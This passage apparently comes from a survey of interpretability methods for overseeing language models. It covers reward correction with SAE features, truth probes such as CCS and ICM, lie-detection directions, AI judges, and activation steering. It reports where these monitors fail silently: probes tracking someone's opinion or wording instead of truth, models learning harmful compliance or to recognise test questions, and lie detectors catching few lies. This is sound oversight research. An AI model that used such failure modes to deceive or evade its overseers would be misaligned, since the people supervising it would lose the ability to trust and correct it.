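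They ran an SAE over each pair of responses, grouped features that tended to be active together, and measured which groups were more active in the preferred response. An interactive display showed each group with a short description and examples. A person using it doesn't need to know the best response to any prompt, only whether a difference such as "agrees with the user's physics theory" is a good reason to prefer a response.

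The researchers applied this to Dolci, an open dataset, before using it to train Llama-3.1-8B. For features measured across the whole dataset, the predicted changes matched the actual changes closely (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, the match was weaker (R² = 0.58). They also found examples that taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and safety tests confirmed that training on Dolci made it comply more often. Nobody had planted this fault, so finding it is better evidence of discovery than most of the audits in the previous section.

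Once a person has rejected a concept, the researchers can subtract it from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward for a response, s measures how strongly the response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The score s can come from an SAE feature, a steering direction or a probe. The effect follows from a standard result about this kind of training, which balances reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best possible model then gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

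π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Replacing r with r′ multiplies this by exp(−λs / β). If two responses are equally good but one scores a point higher for flattery, the correction multiplies the odds of the more flattering response over the other by e^(−λ/β), or about 0.37 when λ equals β. The researchers could do this without knowing the ideal response, but they had to choose λ. When they used the same method to encourage playfulness, a larger λ made the model steadily more playful and less capable.

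They compared this reward correction with inoculation prompting, activation steering during training, and data filtering, which removes examples or individual words that express the concept. Most of the filters used SAE features or probes to decide what to remove, so they were internal methods too, even though they changed only the data. Each method worked in at least some settings:

| Problem | What worked |
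|---|---|
| Traits the researchers had planted, such as cheerfulness | All except word filtering, which was less reliable for broad traits |
| Too much formatting | Reward correction and word filtering worked best |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Reward correction was the most consistent |
| Faults tied to particular kinds of prompt | Only one of the four improved significantly |

Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve responses to harmful requests, and the researchers dropped it from that comparison. Reward correction fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Here, using the models' internals helped beyond what a description in words achieved, and it did so on a realistic training dataset.

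Steering during training was less successful at first. When the researchers steered the model towards refusal on the preferred responses, the trained model became less sensitive to the refusal direction, as if training had compensated for the steering. Steering on the rejected responses, where the dataset discouraged refusals, worked better.

In the formatting tests, corrections aimed at a single habit, such as bold text, often reduced tables and emojis as well, especially when they used a linear probe. Corrections that used SAE features were more precise but reduced the formatting less. The mathematics assumes that each concept contributes separately to the reward, but these concepts evidently overlapped.

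Overlap may also explain the failures on four faults tied to particular prompts: flattery in response to physics theories, questionable fan fiction, recognition of test questions, and invented links to support services and other sensitive resources. The best correction for each reduced the fault on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The model was already flattering on many subjects before preference training, and Dolci contained few clear examples of flattery outside physics. For the fan fiction, the researchers recognised the bad reason and removed the matching examples they could find, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it, apparently because it could still learn from related material.

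## Does a truth direction learned on checkable questions hold on uncheckable ones?

A truth direction learned on checkable questions often works on somewhat harder ones, but it can fail without giving the overseer any sign. A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Removing a bad reason still leaves the overseer without the right answer, but if the model represents that answer and doesn't state it, a truth direction might let the overseer read it.

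Researchers have tried two ways of finding a truth direction for questions without known answers. In easy-to-hard generalisation, they train a probe on questions people can check, as in Inference-Time Intervention, and hope it also works on questions people can't check. In unsupervised methods, they use no known answers and look for a direction with a property that truth should have.

The results depend on whether the researchers used the answers to the hard questions only to score the method or also used some of them to build it.

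### Probes trained on easy questions

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models that they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

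The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured how far each probe closed the gap between untruthful and truthful performance:

gap recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

Here A is the probe's AUROC against the correct answers. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

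These probes were trained on neither Bob's prompts nor the hard questions. The researchers also used only easy questions to choose the layer, taking the earliest one where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. Choosing an early layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the truth. The method used no labels for the hard questions, so an overseer who lacked those labels could follow the same procedure. More capable models gave better results.

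However, the researchers trained every model on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Nobody could do that for questions without known answers, so these models may represent truth more clearly than an ordinary model. The results also varied by subject, with the best type of probe recovering 92% of the gap on review sentiment but only 40% on science questions.

Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. An overseer could use such a detector to decide when to distrust a model, even without knowing the right answer.

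Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested probes on progressively harder tasks in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and", but they did much worse when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country.

Training on a slightly harder task didn't solve this. A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, while one trained on statements about five cities reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer, but the direction learned on the easier task missed most of it. Likewise, probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic.

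The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the drop, and the largest model had only 9 billion parameters. Even so, the tasks were trivial for people. Moving up to counting five cities is a much smaller step than moving from problems experts can solve to problems they can't.

Changing a question's wording can also make a probe worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, trained probes on activations from models asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when the models were instead asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. The researchers compared activations for the same answers under different instructions, found the directions along which the activations differed, and removed those directions from the probe. This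 raised the AUROC to 0.802.

Finding the directions to remove required no labels, but training the original probe did. The method therefore helps with new instructions, but an overseer would still need some known answers to train the probe. It is also unclear whether the probe works on harder questions.

### Consistency instead of labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces labels with the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove a limit on this method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

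CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts from each the average for its ending, so that the probe can't just detect which word came last. It then trains a linear probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the sum of two terms.

If p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probabilities that the two texts are true, p(x⁺) should equal 1 − p(x⁻). The consistency term penalises any difference:

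[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

A probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies this rule perfectly but is useless. The confidence term therefore penalises the smaller of the two outputs:

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Suppose the question is "Are cats mammals?" and the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss reaches zero only when one output is 0 and the other is 1.

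The next example adds a second question and a person, Alice, who wrongly believes sharks are mammals. The table shows three probes with perfect scores.

| Text | Truth | Alice's opinion | Truth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Are sharks mammals? Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Are sharks mammals? No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

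All three have zero loss because their outputs flip between "Yes" and "No". Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give zero loss in this way, even one as arbitrary as whether a question mentions sharks. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.

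The proof shows only that the loss does not favor truth, not that training will find an arbitrary property or that a linear probe could represent every one. The result therefore depends on which property is easiest to find in the activations. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same point about consistency, and reports that CCS did not reliably find a good probe on all nine datasets tested.

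CCS also can't tell truth from its exact opposite (last column of the table), so someone has to choose which end of the direction means "true", usually by using labels. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting language models' false statements, uses its training labels to set the direction of the CCS score. Many tests of "unsupervised" probes therefore use a small amount of supervision.

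A few easy questions could show which end of a truth direction means "true", but that end may mean "false" on hard questions. In some early layers, Poulis and colleagues' probes for simple statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Using labels for the negated statements to choose which end meant "true" would have raised the AUROC to near 1. Labels from the hard cases can therefore hide a complete failure to generalize.

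The main attraction of CCS is that it can learn from hard questions without labels, but in the quirky models it did worse when its training included them. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions and used those to set its direction. When they trained it on all the questions, it recovered only 15%, even though they used correct answers to set its direction. A similar method based on PCA fell from 54% to 36%.

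### When another feature is more prominent

Farquhar and colleagues also tested unsupervised methods on Chinchilla-70B, a language model. They asked it whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The methods identified sentiment well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when it was added. PCA and a clustering method mostly predicted the extra word instead, and many of the CCS probes predicted it perfectly.

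Nobody would expect such words in real data, so the researchers replaced them with a more realistic distraction, a sentence giving Alice's opinion of the review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels predicted sentiment well throughout, so the activations still contained that information.

In another experiment, the model had to identify the topics of short texts after seeing examples of Alice's answers. Alice was right about most topics but always wrong about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies and were accurate on other topics. An overseer who checked such a probe only on texts about films and animals would have found nothing wrong. The researchers could see the problem only because they had labels for the company texts. They left those labels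 out when choosing the probe's direction, so that the choice wouldn't hide the error.

PCA and clustering mostly avoided this last error. Alice's opinions also had less effect on a model trained to follow instructions, where the unsupervised methods picked up an opinion only after she had repeated it several times.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that too many features behave like truth for an overseer to list them and choose the right one. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a language model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs could satisfy the same rule.

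A direction meant to detect lies can also track wording more than truth. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to detect lies without any labelled lies, using the direction given by the difference in a model's activations when it played deceptive and honest characters. When models lied by denying that they knew something, this direction mostly tracked the wording of the denial, whether or not the denial was true.

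The researchers then compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, adding the same scripted denial after each. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. An overseer could use it to learn that a model has an answer, but not what the answer is. It was also unreliable, since none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers.

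### Labels from the model's own predictions

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) doesn't examine activations, despite its name. It uses a model's predictions to label a whole dataset, which makes it a rival to probes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the idea that correct labels should help the model predict one another. They give each set of labels a score:

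score = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part adds up how confidently the model predicts each label yᵢ for an example xᵢ after seeing the other labels, and α sets its weight. The second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true. This discourages giving every example the same label, which would make the labels easy to predict.

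The number of possible labellings is far too large to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search continues.

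The researchers then used the labels to train the same model. The table compares the results with those from training on correct labels, training on human labels, and CCS.

| Task | ICM | Correct or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better reply to a user | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
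| Identifying an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not tested |

The third task compares ICM with labels from individual crowdworkers, and the other tasks compare it with correct labels. CCS did 10 to 28 points worse than ICM, even though the researchers used test labels to choose the best layer and direction for CCS and gave ICM no such help. To make sure that no labels had leaked into ICM, they reran it on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of the researchers reproduced the findings with separate code.

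The author-gender task is the closest of these to oversight of a system that outperforms people. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one more likely to be by a man. Five people recruited for the study were right only 60% of the time. ICM was right about 80% of the time without using those people's labels or the correct ones. The researchers knew the right answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender, and they used those answers only for scoring and for the comparison.

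This is good evidence that a method without labels can draw out an ability that people lack. But "written by a man" is a familiar concept, and language models' training text contains plenty of evidence about how men and women write.

The researchers also built a task that ICM should fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, which is unsurprising because no method could have worked out this preference from the instructions. The model could still have produced a coherent set of labels based on its own idea of a good poem, so a high score shows that the labels fit together but does not show that they express the concept the overseer had in mind.

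### Three difficulties that ordinary tests leave out

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of these methods are too easy. In real use, some other feature may be more prominent than truth, nearly all the available examples may have the same label, and some questions may have no definite answer. They built datasets with each of these difficulties.

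| Difficulty | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Something more prominent than truth | Maths solutions with added cues, political statements, online comments | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Unbalanced training data | Maths solutions, sequences of computer commands | Llama 3.1 8B, and also 70B for the commands |
| Questions without a definite answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Llama 3.1 70B |

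The researchers compared unsupervised probes, including CCS and PCA, with an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also tested bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels some examples, uses those labels as a guide, and repeats the process. They used this method instead of ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels at a much lower cost.

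To test the effect of prominent cues, the researchers showed the model a right and a wrong solution to each maths problem. In one version, the prompt also mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how strongly the model represents the cue.

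The political statements gave a clearer result. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from every method except groups of PCA probes matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. When the researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. An overseer who read these labels as answers to the question in the prompt would be wrong about what they measured.

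Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. CCS and PCA did at least as well when every maths solution in the training data was wrong as when half were right, but much worse when every solution was right. This is a problem for an overseer who doesn't know the answers, because they wouldn't know which of these situations they were in.

The command sequences resembled a real security task, and some downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe on the 70B model reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. That probe was trained only on number comparisons, so the share of safe command sequences could not affect it. On the 8B model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

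Even the score of 0.87 may be too high. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a difference in style could have made the two kinds easier to tell apart.

For questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed right and wrong maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this as

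relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for the maths solutions and X is an equal mixture of scores for solutions and opinions. The result is 50% if both sets of scores have the same distribution. If they have the same average but the scores for opinions vary only a quarter as much, it is ½ / (½ + ⅛) = 80%. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but every method scored below 60% on this measure. They were about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic.

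Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined the two approaches, for example by training a probe to satisfy the CCS loss on the hard questions while also predicting the labels of the easy ones. The second, ensembling, combined 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some tracked truth. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three difficulties. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked facts more than politics. An earlier proposal, which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, made no appreciable difference when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

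The methods could not use labels for the hard examples during training, but the researchers chose the probes' layer by how well CCS performed on the ordinary maths data, and they used labels to set the direction of the unsupervised probes. An overseer without answers would have neither advantage, so the probes would probably do worse in real use.

The study could make the methods look worse than they are, because it didn't test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, and mixing arithmetic with political opinions is artificial. Still, no technique performed reliably on any of the three difficulties, and an overseer without answers might not notice a failure until it caused harm.

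### AI judges and their activations

Companies use language models as judges to compare other models' answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 such judges and asked whether their activations contained better information than their verdicts. Their most striking result was on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately the more attractive one. There, 50 judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6%.

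Choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9% accuracy on LLMBar, so a probe could do well by learning to detect length. The researchers therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% they got after shuffling the labels, so much of the original advantage, but not all of it, came from surface features.

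The table compares five of the eight benchmarks used to test the 50 judges. Verdicts are averaged over both orders of the two answers, which removes any preference for the answer shown first.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
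| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probes helped most where length predicted the human label, and the advantage vanished or reversed where it didn't. They also gave no advantage on two other tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest checking how well length predicts the labels before deciding whether to use a probe. This check needs a sample of human labels, so an overseer who has none can't use it.

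The probes also learned from human labels. The researchers hid the label of each test pair but trained the probe on other labeled pairs from the same benchmark, as an overseer could if they knew the answers to similar cases. They also applied probes trained on other judges to a new judge without any labels for that judge. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points on LLMBar but fell by 1 point on JudgeBench and 3 points on RewardBench 2.

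An overseer with human labels could also use them to fine-tune the judge. With the same number of labels, probes raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, while LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, raised it to 72.4%. By the measure from the first section, reading the activations added −9.0 percentage points. Probes beat a full fine-tune of one large judge, 75.3% to 65.9%, but the researchers had not adjusted that fine-tune's settings and don't claim that probes would beat a well-tuned one.

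## If the model holds the answer internally, does steering bring it out?

Steering can bring out an answer that a probe reads from a model's activations, but in most tests it fixed only a minority of the errors. An overseer who doesn't know which answers are wrong may also introduce more errors than they correct. Steering is attractive because the overseer wouldn't have to supply the answer, only push the model towards what its activations already contain.

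### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. Their 400 cases were short messages or notes about patients. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the other 256 were benign. Two small language models replied to each case in free text, and a program searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

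Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, reported 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, reported 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap, and they tried to close it in four ways:

1. Concept steering set 20 of Steerling's concepts to a fixed value. The researchers chose concepts associated with the type of hazard in the case.
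2. SAE steering took the 20 features in Qwen's middle layer most associated with hazards, and set them to their average level in the hazards Qwen had reported.
3. Activation patching subtracted Qwen's average activations for missed hazards from its average for reported ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 22.
4. Truthfulness steering did the same at layer 23, where the probe had its highest AUROC.

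The last two are the same method applied at neighbouring layers. All four used the physicians' labels, and most were oracle interventions. When choosing the concepts for each case, the researchers left that case out, but they usually had to know what type of hazard it contained. They tested the directions for patching and truthfulness steering on the same 144 hazards they had used to compute them.

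In the table, the counts for concept steering cover only the 132 hazards that a physician had written for the study.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Reported hazards broken | Random control (fixed, broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| SAE steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
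| Truthfulness steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The researchers trained theirs on only 62,662 sets of activations, all from the 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features at a time. Fel and colleagues' SAE for X-rays used 64. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. That is possible, but a coding error that stopped the change from reaching the model would also have produced zeros in every condition, including the random control.

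### Steering the known errors or steering everything

Whether concept steering helps depends on whether the overseer knows which cases the model got wrong. An overseer who knew which 85 hazards Steerling had missed could steer only those and correct 17. One who steered every hazard would correct the same 17 but cause Steerling to miss 25 it had caught, a net loss of 8.

| Hazards reported, out of 132 | Concept steering | Random concepts |
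|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 47 | 47 |
| After steering only the missed hazards | 64 | 73 |
| After steering every hazard | 39 | 44 |

If the methods had been tested only on known errors, both would have looked useful, and the random one would have scored higher. The difference between them was not significant (p = 0.84), so both probably only disturbed the model.

Randomly reassigning Steerling's 47 reports among the 132 hazards would, on average, fix about 30 missed hazards and break about 30 reported ones. The random control came close to this, fixing 26 and breaking 29. Steerling's original answers were also not much better than guesses, since it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases.

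Strangely, the setting that gave 17 fixes switched the hazard concepts off, which should make a model miss more hazards if the concepts mean what their names suggest. But there was little to switch off, because 99.92% of Steerling's concept values were already below 0.01.

Truthfulness steering did much better at strength 10, where steering every hazard would raise the number Qwen reported from 65 to 80 of 144. The researchers ran out of computing time before running a random control at that strength. At strength 5, truthfulness steering had a net gain of 10 while a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the truthfulness direction probably contributed something.

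But an overseer can't steer only the hazards, because the task is to find them. They would have to steer all 400 cases, and Basu and colleagues don't report how steering changed the results for the benign ones. Before steering, Qwen had correctly cleared 216 of these. If steering caused a net increase of more than 15 false alarms, it would add more errors than it removed, although a missed hazard is usually worse than a false alarm.

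This omission matters because a model that flagged every message would fix all 79 missed hazards and break none of the 65 reported ones. The steering direction came from the difference between hazards Qwen reported and hazards it missed. It might simply make urgent advice more likely, regardless of the patient.

### Were the missed hazards really missed?

The keyword search also missed many warnings because the models often wrote advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list of phrases. When the researchers used a better search on Qwen's original replies, the share of hazards counted as reported rose from 45% to 73%. That is 40 more hazards, compared with a net gain of 15 from the best steering.

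Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw affects steered and unsteered replies equally, so it does not bias their estimates of steering's effect. That isn't very convincing. If steering changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", the search would count that as a fix even though the advice was the same. The steering direction also came from comparing replies the search recognised with replies it didn't, so it may partly represent a style of wording.

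The better baseline also leaves less to gain, because Qwen would start with 105 reported hazards and 39 missed ones. If strong steering still fixed 24% of the missed hazards and broke 6% of the reported ones, it would fix about 9 and break about 6.

The size of the original gap is also misleading. The 53 percentage points are the difference between an AUROC of 98.2% and a detection rate of 45%, which measure different things. Comparing accuracy is fairer, and there the probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly while Qwen classified 70% correctly, again based on the original keyword search.

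### What the probe may have read

The probe could have been accurate partly because it recognised the source of each case. A physician wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 (66%) were hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and 12 (6%) were hazards. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every patient message a non-hazard would have an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%.

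The source of the cases can't fully explain the probe's accuracy. Of the 400 cases, 80 went against the pattern (68 benign physician-written cases and 12 real hazards). The probe made only about 15 errors in total, so it must have classified at least about 65 of those 80 correctly.

The probe could still have relied on vocabulary. The physician-written hazards came from 18 categories, including overdose, suicide risk and anaphylaxis, and a classifier might recognise many of them from single words. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at the first layer, where activations have combined little information from different words. Basu and colleagues do not report results within each source or compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words. Either analysis would help show whether Qwen had computed that a case was dangerous or only represented the words a trained classifier needs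 to detect the danger.

A more extreme example is Zolfaghari (2026), *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari trained pairs of models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes to tell their activations apart. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.9997, but these fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance, on paraphrased questions. Steering along the probe direction did not reliably change how often the model was wrong, and at high strengths it often made the model repeat words.

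The medical probe was also trained on physicians' answers to other cases. An overseer with a few hundred labelled cases could train the same probe and use its verdicts directly, without steering the model to agree. Basu and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which a probe flags cases for human review. They did not test fine-tuning on the same labels, which would have been the natural comparison.

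These results may also be weak evidence about current models, because both models tested were small. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) looked for a similar gap in leading models' cancer treatment decisions. It found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, a model's written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its decision did not follow it. The study did not examine activations, so its measure is different, but it suggests that when leading models make a wrong decision, they have seldom written down the right one first.

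### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Even a probe that reads the right property may not provide a direction that changes it. Suppose one activation, A, equals a message's urgency plus its length, and another, B, equals its length alone. The best detector of urgency is A − B, because the lengths cancel out. But if urgent and routine messages are equally long on average, their average activations differ only in A. Steering along A − B raises A and lowers B by the same amount, so much of the change is to B, which does not depend on urgency.

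Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this using a family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of averages, Σ describes how activations vary together among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes full use of Σ, as the A − B detector does. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Δμ.

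They tested these directions on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that it changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But when used to steer the models towards true answers, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of averages.

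The result was less clear for positive and negative sentiment, where steering with the best detector worked about as well as steering with the difference of averages. In both cases, though, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best detection direction was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

This explains why an AUROC of 0.982 didn't guarantee that steering would work, but not why the results in medical triage were weak, since Basu and colleagues had already steered along a difference of averages.

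Some directions also steer a model well but detect their concept poorly. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found that directions learned by fine-tuning changed models' behaviour effectively but detected the relevant concepts only slightly better than random directions. On several tasks, they could even steer along a random direction if the steering strength adapted to the text. So successful steering doesn't show that a direction represents the concept it is named after.

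### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of detection and steering. It tested how well each method could detect 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and make two Gemma models write about them. A language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

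| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference of averages detected concepts equally well, but the probe scored less than half as high on steering. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

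Prompting did best even though the supervised methods had 144 labelled examples of each concept. Another language model wrote the instruction for each concept, given only the concept itself. As with steering towards yoga, the target was known in all of these tests, and someone who had to guess the target would do worse.

Several teams have since narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) chose SAE features by matching them to the tags on online forum posts. These features steered almost as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE features, because the concepts were simpler and prompting also scored higher on them than in the original benchmark. *HyperSteer* (2025) trained a network to generate steering vectors, which came close to prompting on concepts from the network's training data.

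*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) is the clearest case of steering matching or beating prompting. They noticed that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They trained small models to imitate the prompt's pattern, and the resulting steering compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on tests of adopting a persona. However, because the small models learn from a prompt, the overseer must already be able to describe the behaviour they want.

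Hsu and colleagues report the best result against fine-tuning. Their method learns how strongly to steer at each point in the text:

strength = c · [h, 1]

Here h is the current list of activations with a 1 added at the end, and c is a vector learned from example replies. With ten example replies for each of 11 tasks, such as translation or step-by-step reasoning, the method matched or beat LoRA and a related form of fine-tuning. However, it also used between 50 and 200 labelled prompts per task to find the steering direction, while fine-tuning used only the ten replies. The hiring test, where removing race and gender directions worked better than a prompt, is still a stronger example for overseers because it needed no right answers.

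### Predicting when steering will work

An overseer might accept an unreliable method if they could tell when it had failed. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. They counted a reply as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and included the concept. Across all strengths, 11% to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and method. Weak steering usually left the concept out, strong steering usually made the text incoherent, and the range that worked in between varied by concept.

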